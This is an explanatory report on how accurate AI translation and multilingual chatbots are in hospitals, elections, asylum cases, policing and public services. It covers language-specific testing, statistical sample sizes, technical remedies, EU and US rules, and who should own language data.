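Hospitals usually give departing patients written instructions on which medicines to take and when to come back. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared translations by Microsoft's software and by professional translators of 34 sets of real instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital, in four languages. Other professional translators graded 148 short sections without knowing which version they were reading. The table shows how often a section, or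 a whole set of instructions, contained an error likely to delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

| Language | Sections, software | Sections, professional | Whole sets, software | Whole sets, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

In Spanish, the difference between the software and the professionals could be due to chance. In Somali, almost every set had a serious error. Across the four languages, errors included turning a feeding tube into a "test tube" and warning of changes in "poetry" instead of sensation after surgery. One translation described when a child with worsening symptoms needs rescue medicine but left out the instruction to give it.

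A parent who reads only Somali cannot spot that omission, and neither can a doctor who reads only English. It would come to light only if a bilingual colleague checked the translation or the parent was worried enough to phone the ward. No family received these test translations, so the study measures only the risk of harm.

The comparison between software and professionals is more reliable than the comparison between languages, because each language had its own graders. The graders may also have recognised the software's style. The hospital chose a conventional translation program because it feared that a large language model would invent text. It adapted the program to its own documents for Vietnamese, but the vendor didn't offer that option for Somali.

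Large language models may be the better choice. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) tested three tools on four short sets of instructions. Google Translate and Microsoft Copilot each produced potentially harmful text in two of the four sets in Albanian and one in Portuguese. ChatGPT-4 produced none in either language, and none of the tools produced any in Vietnamese. But the study included only 12 translations by ChatGPT-4, and a tool that produced such text in a fifth of all translations would still have about a 7% chance of producing none in 12 (0.8¹²).

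A high score for single sentences can also hide a high error rate for whole documents. In *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, Kong, Fernandez and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate both translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese. At 90% accuracy, a four-sentence passage has about a 34% chance of containing at least one error, although many such errors would be harmless.

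ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate both did worse in Russian. *Beyond translation*, a review of AI interpreting in healthcare, gives their accuracy as about 89% and 80% respectively, with potentially harmful errors in up to 6% of the Russian instruction sets. A shortage of data is an unlikely cause, because Russian text is plentiful online.

### When the alternative is a page in English

Professional translation is safer in most of these languages, but few patients get it. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received their discharge instructions in that language. According to Martos and colleagues, a professional translation usually takes several days, by which time the family is at home. Many clinicians already use tools such as Google Translate informally instead, according to *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge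 Instructions*.

The software in Seattle would have been a clear improvement for a Spanish-speaking family that would otherwise get a page in English, because it made serious errors about as rarely as the professionals did and was available immediately. The Somali version is harder to defend, even compared with no translation at all. Parents who get a page in English know they can't read it and may ask for help, which they have no reason to do if they get a Somali page that omits the rescue medicine.

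The Vietnamese and Chinese versions fall in between. Most of their sections were usable or nearly so, but more than four in five complete sets of instructions contained a serious error. Whether a family is better off with one of these versions than with the English one depends on what other help they have, such as a relative who reads English or a nurse who explains the instructions through an interpreter before they leave.

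Having a person correct machine translations can recover much of the lost safety in less time than a full professional translation takes. In *Evaluating human in the loop strategies* (2025), corrected translations took an average of 7.1 minutes, compared with 16.8 for fully professional ones. Evaluators also preferred the corrected versions more often (46.5% against 28.4%). But the method requires someone who reads the language, and such people are hardest to find for the languages the software translates worst.

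### Questions about voting

In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) audited six chatbots for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies disinformation. In June 2026, they asked each chatbot 20 questions about each of ten US states, in English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. Fifteen were ordinary questions about registering and voting, and five contained false or misleading claims.

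On the ordinary questions, 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones. That is a gap of 16 percentage points, or 23% of the English score, although the audit's summary calls it "16 percent". About ten of those points came from a larger share of answers that were correct but left out something a voter needed. In English, 12% of answers were outdated or wrong, compared with 18% in Spanish.

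| Chatbot | Accurate and complete, English | Accurate and complete, Spanish | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 60–64% | 20–24 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 50% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 40% | 24 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% | 23 |

The range for Gemini follows from the audit's statements that its accuracy fell by more than 20 points and that it wasn't among the four chatbots that scored below 60% in Spanish. GPT-5.5 scored higher in Spanish than four of the other five chatbots did in English.

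General-knowledge exams didn't predict this gap, because some leading models score nearly the same on them in Spanish and English. One likely reason is that local election rules change often, so a chatbot has to look them up. Only a third of the answers that cited no source were complete, and among those in Spanish, fewer than one in ten were. De la Fuente and colleagues think the chatbots probably hadn't searched the web in those cases. If so, developers could close part of the gap by making the chatbots search as reliably in Spanish as in English.

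Some errors could stop a person's vote from being counted. In 2026, an Arizona voter whose signature doesn't match the one on file has five calendar days after the election to fix the problem, but five of the six chatbots gave the old deadline of five business days. For an election on Tuesday 3 November, the deadline was Sunday 8 November, and a voter who trusted one of those five could have turned up two days late. Other answers suggested that anyone could return another person's ballot, which can be a crime in some states.

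Neither of those mistakes is specific to Spanish, where omissions were the bigger problem. When the researchers asked whether people could vote by mail, 77% of English answers were complete, compared with 42% of Spanish ones. Literal translation also led the systems to confuse polling places with county election offices.

If a chatbot leaves out a deadline, the voter is unlikely to notice until an official rejects the ballot, and can then correct the problem only within the time state law allows. Voters usually have a good alternative to a chatbot, since election offices publish the rules and answer the phone. That alternative is weaker for voters who rely on Spanish in counties that provide little in the language.

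The audit can't show whether anyone lost a vote. It probably overstates the national error rate, because the researchers chose several states for their recent changes in election law. They asked each question only once and tested every chatbot except Meta's through a developer connection instead of the public app, which may have extra safeguards. With 150 answers per language, GPT-5.5's gap of seven points could be partly due to chance, but chance can't plausibly explain gaps of more than 20 points.

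The chatbots rejected the false claims at nearly the same rate in both languages, in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. News organisations had already debunked many of these claims, so the chatbots had plenty of material to draw on. A new local rumour might be harder for them to reject in either language.

### Asylum claims that changed in translation

Officials often judge whether asylum seekers are telling the truth by comparing one account with another, so a single mistranslated word can lead to a claim being rejected. Techdirt's *How Refugee Applications Are Being Lost In (Machine) Translation*, which draws on reporting by Rest of World, describes a Pashto-speaking woman who had fled Afghanistan. She told interviewers that she had gone through one event alone, but a translation tool had changed "I" to "we" in her written statement. A US court rejected her claim because the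 two accounts didn't match.

Uma Mirkhail, a translator of Afghan languages, found the mistake when she reviewed the documents. The woman may not have been able to check the English, and a judge who didn't read Pashto would have seen only a contradiction. Finding the mistake required someone to read both versions, and nobody did so until after the refusal.

Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond’s language rights interventions* describes another case, involving a Spanish-speaking survivor of domestic violence. She said she was abused by "mi jefe", which literally means "my boss" but is also a colloquial term for a father. The software translated this as "my boss", which made the abuse look like a workplace dispute, and officials initially denied her asylum. She won her case after human translators corrected the account.

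These cases show that a mistranslation can contribute to a refusal and that a human translator can sometimes reverse it, but not how common this is. Context's *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* reports one translator's estimate that 40% of the Afghan asylum cases he had worked on had problems due to machine translation. People often go to such translators because something has already gone wrong, so the share among all Afghan claims is probably lower. Respond Crisis Translation, the source of both the estimate and the "mi jefe" case, provides human translation and campaigns for it.

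It is also unclear how much the US immigration system uses these tools. An article in the AI Incident Database cites a 2019 ProPublica report that officials were told to use Google Translate when checking asylum applicants' social media accounts. Futurism, drawing on The Guardian, says that immigration officials were also told to use free translation programs with people they detained. A government app turned one page of common questions into a string of letters when set to Haitian Creole. Readers would see at once that the page was wrong, but they could miss an error such as "we" in place of "I".

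Human interpreters also create inconsistencies. Shehadeh (2026) explains that UK asylum claimants often have different interpreters at different hearings, and that the written record can change even when their account doesn't. The Home Office then tends to treat the difference as a reason to doubt the claimant. None of these reports makes a fair comparison, which would count errors by interpreters and software on the same interviews. One clear advantage of interpreters is that they can ask whether "jefe" means a boss or a father.

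Poor English can count against a claimant even when no software is involved. Canadian Lawyer's *Federal Court criticizes refugee division’s finding that Ethiopian lawyer’s letter is fraudulent* describes a tribunal that treated grammatical errors in a letter as evidence of forgery. A court later set the decision aside. Machine translation might have helped, since it usually produces grammatical English.

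Some people without a professional translator already use chatbots to translate. In a UK appeal decided in October 2026, a witness had written a letter in Arabic, translated it with ChatGPT and asked his daughter to compare the versions. Lee (2026), in *AA v SOSHD*, explains that the judge realised a chatbot had been used only because the letter ended with an offer to adapt it to a more formal format. The lawyers who submitted the letter hadn't mentioned the chatbot.

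Nobody argued that the translation was wrong or that the letter deserved less weight because software had translated it. Using software this way may be reasonable for a witness who can't afford a translator, especially if a bilingual person checks the result. But the daughter wasn't an independent checker, and the tribunal might never have asked who translated the letter if it hadn't contained the stray sentence.

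### Evidence that claimants can't check

Germany also uses software to assess where asylum seekers without documents come from. *When Your Voice Becomes Evidence* (Vallorani, 2026) describes how applicants talk about a picture over the phone in their native language. The software then compares the recording with stored voice samples and gives a probability for each possible country of origin. German authorities have acknowledged an error margin of 15%. They haven't disclosed the source of most of the voice samples; the exception is a collection of Levantine Arabic bought from the University of Pennsylvania.

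Even with a 15% error rate, the software can be wrong in most of the cases where it contradicts an applicant. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants are truthful about their origin and 100 aren't, and the software is wrong 15% of the time in both groups. It would contradict 135 truthful applicants and 85 untruthful ones, so it would be wrong in 61% of those cases. The real figure depends on how many applicants misstate their origin, which nobody knows exactly.

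The average could also hide large differences between dialects. A speaker from a remote valley in Afghanistan may sound unlike anyone in the database, and Vallorani warns that the software is more likely to misidentify people from remote areas and minority communities. An applicant can dispute the result but can't inspect the samples behind it. The alternatives, a longer interview about the applicant's home region or an analysis by a linguist, can also be wrong, but the interviewer or linguist can explain their reasons and answer a challenge.

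The UK uses AI to summarise asylum interviews instead of translating them. According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, the Home Office doesn't tell claimants about the summaries, and its experts checked only 0.3% of those produced between April and July 2026. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 45 of 203 summaries (22%) failed a Home Office check. Claimants may correct the record of their interview, but they never see the summary that the official reads.

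Neither source gives results by language or nationality, so these figures don't show a gap between languages. They also don't show that 22% of decisions were wrong, since an official can still read the full interview and some of the failures may have been minor. But many claimants speak through an interpreter, so the summary adds a second point at which their account can change. Only the official is in a position to catch an error in the summary, which is partly meant to save them from reading the full interview.

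### Immigration courts and benefits offices

In 2023, EOIR, the agency that runs US immigration courts, told judges that people with limited English must have an interpreter in court and that many would also need reasonable access to translation outside court. Its acting director cancelled that guidance in February 2025, calling its tone patronising and its lawfulness questionable (Owen, 2025, *Cancellation of Director's Memorandum 23-02*). If people get less help with documents outside court, more of them may turn to free translation software. The cancellation doesn't order anyone to use machine translation, and the right to a fair hearing comes from law that a memo can't change.

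There is much less evidence for this concern in benefits offices. Olofsson (2025) writes in *When AI Can't Understand Your Language, Democracy Breaks Down* that multilingual portals misinterpret questions in lower-resource languages and can give people incorrect guidance about benefits, but the article describes no case in which someone lost a payment as a result. The risk is plausible because benefit rules, like election rules, are local, detailed and subject to change. The voting audit suggests checking for answers that are correct in general but omit the deadline or the one document the claimant needs.

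A benefits error may also be easier to miss than an error in an asylum refusal. The refusal comes with a written decision, which a lawyer often examines. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone that they don't qualify for benefits, they may not apply, so there is no decision to appeal and no file for an auditor to read.

### Police and emergency calls

*The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026), a post on the interpreter's blog The Professional Interpreter, describes a man whom police arrested because software had translated an innocent greeting as a threat. The description matches a 2017 case in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his Arabic "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. Police released him within hours, once they realised the mistake. Any officer who read Arabic could have prevented the arrest with a quick look at the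 original post.

The same blog mentions a court that excluded evidence because a machine translation hadn't conveyed the meaning of a police officer's question. In a Kansas case of this kind, an officer used Google Translate to ask a Spanish-speaking driver for permission to search his car. The Spanish translation was closer to asking whether the officer could look for the car. In 2018, a judge ruled that the driver hadn't clearly consented and excluded the drugs found in the search.

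In Kansas, the error harmed the prosecution as well as the driver's rights, and a court could correct it because the conversation was recorded. Many roadside conversations aren't. An interpreter on the phone would have been slower, but the officer was asking for consent to a search, which isn't an emergency.

Police usually treat a face match as a lead to confirm by other means, but some matches have still led to wrongful arrests. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a blurred security camera image to his driving licence photo. A security contractor who had seen only the video then picked him out of a set of photographs. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

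The second step did not independently confirm the match. A face-matching system returns people who resemble the suspect, so a witness who compares their photographs with the same blurred image is likely to make the same mistake. Detectives could have caught the error by checking where Williams was at the time of the theft. One case can't show whether the software misidentifies Black people more often, but tests have found that some systems do.

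Emergency calls leave the least time to check a translation, and there is little public evidence on how well machine translation works in them. The nearest evidence comes from *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, a small study of ordinary clinic conversations that found frequent, clinically significant errors. A caller reporting a fire may also be speaking quickly over background noise.

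Even so, imperfect translation may be easiest to justify in emergency calls. If no interpreter can join the call for several minutes, a rough translation that conveys "fire" and a street name could save a life. The dispatcher can reduce the risk by reading the address back and sending help before the conversation is complete. If an interpreter is available within seconds, the software offers much less benefit but carries the same risk of sending an ambulance to the wrong street.

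## What can schools and agencies do about it?

The most useful steps are to test a system in every language it will serve, choose the model based on those results, and give people a way to reach a human when it fails. Technical remedies, such as translating questions into English first, help some models but not others. The law offers little help for now, because the European Union's data requirements for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 and AI companies' promises to test in more languages are voluntary.

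### Testing before use

A test should contain the questions people really ask. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in the West. A health test translated from English may barely mention it, so a chatbot could pass in Hindi without anyone checking what it tells patients about the disease. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project built a test called Samiksha with Indian community health workers, who know which terms patients use and how long an answer they want.

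A benefits office could do the same on a small scale by taking real questions from its phone lines, removing personal details, and asking staff who speak the language to list what a complete answer must include. In the audit of voting questions, many Spanish answers were accurate but left out something the voter needed, and a grader without such a list would probably have passed them.

Reviewers need to know both the language and the subject. A Somali speaker who doesn't know the benefit rules can miss a wrong deadline, and a benefits officer who doesn't read Somali can't check the answer. The Frontier Model Forum recommends reviewers with both kinds of knowledge for tests of dangerous abilities. It also advises developers to check a model judge against people separately in each language, and to report how often human raters disagree. Results should be broken down by language and, where it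 matters, by dialect or script.

Asking each question several times is also worthwhile, since models can be less consistent in languages with little text. But repetition can't replace a larger set of questions. Asking 20 questions ten times produces 200 answers, but they cover only 20 questions.

### How many questions are enough?

Suppose a chatbot would answer 90% of all possible questions correctly in English and 80% in Somali. The number of test questions needed in each language to detect that difference is roughly

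questions = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.8. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to the usual 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The result is 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 questions per language. The table shows what happens with other numbers.

| Questions per language | Smallest measured gap that would count as significant | Chance of detecting a true fall from 90% to 80% |
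|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 points | 14% |
| 50 | 14 points | 29% |
| 100 | 10 points | 52% |
| 200 | 7 points | 81% |
| 400 | 5 points | 98% |

With 20 questions, we would expect the chatbot to answer 18 correctly in English and 16 in Somali, and a difference of two could easily be luck. In about a quarter of such tests, it would score at least as high in Somali as in English. An agency that relied on one of those tests would probably conclude that the chatbot worked equally well in both languages.

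If both languages use the same questions, fewer questions may be enough. In the best case, where the chatbot fails every question in Somali that it fails in English, about 75 would be enough. Locally written questions differ between languages, so using them doesn't reduce the number needed.

Smaller differences require much larger samples to detect. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% requires about 680 questions per language. A university checking whether an AI detector falsely flags 3% of non-native writers and 1% of native ones needs about 770 essays from each group, all known to be written by humans. Few schools could collect that many, but an education ministry or exam board could run the test once and publish the results.

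### A test in Kazakh and Mongolian

*Left Behind* (Beibitkhan, March 2026) shows both the value of testing by language and the limits of a small test. Beibitkhan wrote 50 questions in English, Kazakh and Mongolian, ten each on facts, reasoning, technical knowledge, Kazakh culture and Mongolian culture. Kazakh has about 19 million speakers and Mongolian about 6 million.

Eight models answered every question under five conditions, producing 2,000 responses. They answered once in English and twice in each of the other languages, first directly and then with instructions to translate the question into English, answer it in English and translate the answer back. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the responses, giving each one up to two marks for accuracy, two for fluency and two for completeness. The table shows the percentage of available marks awarded.

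| Models | English | Kazakh, direct | Kazakh, through English | Mongolian, direct | Mongolian, through English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 Pro | 92.2 | 88.2 | 87.1 | 87.3 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3, DeepSeek V3.2 | 91.2 | 79.2 | 81.3 | 75.3 | 79.7 |
| Aya Expanse | 82.3 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| All eight | 90.7 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 74.0 | 74.6 |

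Across all eight models, direct answers scored 13.8 points lower in Kazakh than in English and 16.7 points lower in Mongolian. Aya Expanse alone accounts for more than half of each gap, although Beibitkhan describes the gap as consistent. Without that model, the gaps shrink to about 6 and 8 points. For the five models in the first row, which learned mainly from English, they are only 4 and 5 points.

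Aya often replied in Kyrgyz when the question was in Kazakh. The two languages are closely related and have similar alphabets, so an official who reads neither might not notice. Beibitkhan recognised the mistake from Kyrgyz words and the absence of letters that only Kazakh uses, and a program could check for both before a reply goes out. The paper says Aya was built for more than 100 languages, but that is true of an earlier model, Aya 101. Aya's developer, Cohere, lists 23 languages for Aya Expanse, and neither Kazakh nor Mongolian is among them. A buyer should therefore check the language list for the exact version on offer and run a short test, since even 20 questions would have exposed a failure this large.

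Going through English raised the scores of Qwen3 and DeepSeek by 2.2 points in Kazakh and 4.3 in Mongolian. Beibitkhan classes these two models as bilingual because they were also trained on a lot of Chinese. Going through English slightly lowered the average for the five English-first models. Aya gained 4.3 points in Kazakh and none in Mongolian, but its answers were still useless.

A set of 50 questions is too small to establish these gains. Two models answering 50 questions each could earn a total of 600 marks, so a gain of 2.2 percentage points is about 13 marks. Two or three answers rising from no marks to full marks would account for it. Each model answered each question only once per condition, and Beibitkhan worked alone, so no second person checked the judge's marks. The large difference between the groups of models is better supported than the benefit of translation.

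### Which technical remedies work?

For most schools, the best technical remedy is to choose a different model. In Kazakh, the English-first models lost 4 points and the bilingual models lost 12, and this gap is much larger than the difference translation made. A stronger model may cost more, and a school that must keep pupils' data on its own computers may not be able to use it.

Training models on more text in the language has the best evidence, although developers have to do most of that work. Janeiro and colleagues raised a small Spanish model's trivia score by 17 points with new training text, and safety training in 12 languages made a large model refuse harmful requests more reliably in all of them. Collecting data for one service can also be practical. The Center for Global Development's *A Roadmap for AI That Speaks the World’s Languages* describes how Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan organisation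 for pregnant women and newborns, adapted its service with more than a million real questions and answers. The roadmap gives no before-and-after scores, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

The content of the data matters as well as the amount. Recordings of young men in cities may do little to help a system understand an elderly woman in a village with a bad phone line. A Rwandan mother may speak Kinyarwanda at home but use French words for health, so a clinic's training and test data should include that mixture.

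Some languages lack even the tools people need to write the missing text. Pava, Mullaney and colleagues, in *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?*, estimate that more than 6,000 of the world's roughly 7,000 living languages lack proper support on mainstream devices and software. Mongolian has sizeable collections of text, but support for its scripts is still incomplete or inconsistent. If a language has no usable keyboard or font, an agency would probably do more good by funding those before a chatbot.

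An agency can easily test whether translating into English first helps by running its 200 questions with and without translation. The wider evidence is mixed, since a similar instruction sometimes helped in the Southeast Asian tests but did little in *PluraMath*. Translation can also garble names and local terms, so the method seems a poor fit for questions about local institutions.

Better tokenizers mainly save money and time. The evidence that they also make answers more accurate comes from small models. A school can't replace a finished model's tokenizer, but before choosing a model it can count how many tokens its own letters and worksheets take.

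Bhatia and colleagues suggest building smaller models for families of related languages. This may help languages that large developers neglect, but the regional models in the Southeast Asian tests did no better than general-purpose ones. A regional model may still suit a government that doesn't want a foreign company to be able to switch off its services. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reports that Arthur Mensch raised this concern at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, though he has a commercial interest in it because he runs Mistral, a French company that sells an alternative.

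### Safeguards once a system is in use

A chatbot will often reply in whatever language a person uses, even if nobody has tested it in that language. An agency can switch on only the languages that pass testing and show everyone else a short message, translated by a person, that explains how to reach an interpreter. The pass mark should depend on how much harm an error could do. A wrong answer about eligibility can leave a family unable to pay its rent, while a rough answer about opening hours does little damage. Switching a language off also has a drawback, since people may wait a long time for an interpreter.

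An agency has to use the person's own language when it offers an interpreter, and make the offer before the person reaches a menu in English. For written statements, the agency should keep the original beside the translation and tell whoever decides the case that software produced the translation. The Afghan woman whose "I" was translated as "we" needed somebody to compare the two versions before the court ruled.

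A right to appeal helps only people who know that a decision went against them and can read the reasons. The notice of the decision should explain, in their language, what role the software played and who can overturn the result. When an AI detector flags an essay, a school could treat the flag as a reason to talk to the student and look at drafts, but never as sufficient proof that the student used AI. A student who struggles to defend an essay in spoken English should be able to bring an interpreter.

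Counting complaints by language can reveal problems that testing missed, but a low count may be misleading. Suppose 10,000 English speakers use a service and make 50 complaints, while 400 Somali speakers make none. At the English speakers' rate, we would expect only two complaints from the Somali speakers, so there is a 14% chance of getting none even if the service is just as bad for them. The service could also be much worse for them and still get no complaints if the complaint form is only in English or people don't realise that an answer was wrong.

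A more reliable check is to have a bilingual reviewer read a random sample of conversations in each language. If 5% of conversations contained a serious error, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The agency should also repeat its original test whenever the supplier changes the model, because a new version can do worse in one language even if its average across languages improves.

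These safeguards are based on how known failures happened rather than on controlled trials. A small school may be unable to afford them in every language its pupils speak. It could then limit the software to tasks where mistakes are easy to notice and correct.

### Which rules are binding?

| Measure | Legally binding? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, data requirements for high-risk education and public-service systems | Yes | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
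| Title VI of the US Civil Rights Act | Yes, for programmes that receive federal money | In force |
| US federal guidance on language access | No | Several departments have withdrawn theirs |
| New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | No | Companies agreed to them in February 2026 |

The EU's AI Act sets the most detailed requirements. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists education and access to essential public services and benefits among the Act's high-risk areas. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, developers of high-risk systems must use data that are relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. The data must suit the people and place the system is intended for. Developers must also check the data for gaps and for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination.

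The article doesn't mention languages. Olofsson (2026), in *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded*, correctly objects that the Act never requires a high-risk system to perform equally well in the languages of the people it serves. The data requirements could still matter, though. A company that trained an essay grader only on native speakers' work and sold it to schools with many immigrant pupils would find it hard to argue that its data represented those pupils. Regulators and courts have not yet settled how far the data requirements cover language.

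Many school uses of AI fall outside the high-risk rules. In the European Commission's examples for education, software that proposes grades is high-risk if the marks contribute to a final evaluation, and so is software that monitors exams for cheating. A chatbot that answers general questions about admissions is not high-risk, and neither is a program that checks homework for plagiarism against existing texts. The same is true of software that only translates documents submitted with an application, which the Commission treats as preparatory work.

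Homework is excluded on the grounds that nobody is monitoring a student during a test, and the same reasoning would seem to exclude AI detectors used on ordinary essays. If so, a tool that can lead directly to an accusation would not have to meet the data requirements. Excluding translation is also optimistic, since a mistranslated grade or reference could change an admissions decision.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for education, public services and the other sensitive uses on the same list. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits office could therefore use an older system for more than three years from now without meeting the requirements.

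One reason for the delay is that the technical standards aren't ready. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. Until the others appear, developers have no agreed method for deciding when data are representative enough.

The July regulation also made testing easier by letting agencies and schools that use AI systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, in order to detect and correct bias. They may do so only when strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. Without such data, it can be impossible to tell whether a system treats one group worse.

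In the United States, the main legal duties of schools and agencies come from two laws. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by national origin in any programme that receives federal money, and a 1974 law requires public schools to take appropriate action to overcome pupils' language barriers. Neither law sets an accuracy standard for translation software, but schools and agencies that use it must still meet these duties.

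The federal government has withdrawn most of the guidance that explained these duties. In March 2025, President Trump made English the official language and cancelled an order from 2000 on access for people with limited English. The Justice Department withdrew its own guidance that April (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, *President Trump and DOJ Recommended Agencies Narrow Language Access Resources*, 2025). In July the department told federal agencies to minimise non-essential services in other languages (National Law Review). In August the Education Department withdrew a 2015 letter on English learners, which was never legally binding (Education Week, 2025). The Department of Homeland Security withdrew its guidance in July 2026 (AILA, *DHS Notice of Rescission of 2011 Limited English Proficiency Guidance*, 2026).

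The departments have changed their advice, but they can't repeal the law. Dynamic Language's *DHS Rescinded Its Title VI Language Access Guidance* points out that, according to the Homeland Security notice, organisations the department funds have a "continuing obligation" to comply with Title VI. The company sells translation services, so it benefits when clients take that obligation seriously. According to PolicyRisk, a federal notice to organisations that receive public money also warns that denying someone language help can be evidence of discrimination. School districts now get less explanation of what they have to do, and federal agencies are probably less likely to check.

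The New Delhi commitments deal with language directly but have no legal force. Leading AI companies announced them on 19 February 2026. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere, along with the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. The companies promised to publish anonymised statistics about how people use their systems and to strengthen testing in under-represented languages and cultures.

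Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, told Nolan that it was a good sign to have any commitments at all and that he hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Bhatia and colleagues worry that companies could treat the commitments as a formality, and want them to publish detailed results and open their models to independent testers. If a company tested in dozens of languages but published only one average, a school in Lagos could not use it to learn how well the model handles Yoruba.

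A buyer can make a developer's voluntary promise binding by writing it into the contract. In the Undark opinion piece *When AI Doesn’t Understand You*, Angelo Valerio Toma calls for compulsory language audits of AI in public services and for procurement standards based on UNESCO's guidelines. Without waiting for either, an agency can require results for each language on the agency's own test, notice before the model changes, and the right to end the contract if scores fall. A single school has little bargaining power with a large developer, so these terms are easier to get when a ministry or a group of districts does the buying.

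### Who should own and pay for language data?

The Center for Global Development argues for sharing language data openly. One organisation's use of a dataset leaves no less for others, and wide sharing lets speakers choose between local services and the largest models. But a company that pays to collect data and shares it also helps its competitors, so each company has a reason to wait for another to pay. Companies may never earn enough revenue from speakers with low incomes to overcome that incentive to wait.

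The Center therefore proposes a central fund that would pay people for useful contributions, with money from governments, charities, AI companies and international bodies. The proposal is modeled on the fund that encouraged manufacturers to supply pneumococcal vaccines to poor countries. Members of the communities would check the quality of the data, and payment would ideally depend on how many people gained a useful service. The Center admits that nobody yet has a good way to trace one contribution through a model's training to its effect on a service. Reviewers could also collude to approve one another's work.

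Olofsson objects that adding a community's language to a model doesn't give the community any say over it. Outsiders usually decide what data to collect and how to label and use them. Olofsson favours the approach of Masakhane, a network of more than 2,000 African researchers, which holds that communities should own their data and decide how others may use them. Pava and colleagues attribute low trust partly to a long history of exploitation. AI researchers often use Bible translations because they provide matching text in many languages, but these translations remind some communities of missionaries and colonial rule.

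Both sides want local people to do the checking, but they disagree about whether a community should be able to refuse a particular use of its data. People who share data still have it, but they can lose control over how others use it. Somebody who records their voice to help a school build a reading tool might object if an immigration agency used the recording to judge where asylum seekers come from. Ownership could give them grounds to refuse, although it would be hard to enforce against developers who don't disclose their training data. Refusing everyone would also keep the language out of the large models that currently give the best answers.

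Pava and colleagues report that Welsh and Māori both have good digital tools despite limited data, Welsh through government support and Māori through community-led projects. But both communities live in wealthy countries, and speakers of Lao or Hausa may not find a government or charity willing to pay as much.

Schools and agencies hold the kind of text that developers lack, such as a pupil's messages to a tutor in Krio or a claimant's description of an illness in Somali. A contract should state whether the supplier may train on this text and, if so, how people can refuse without losing the service.
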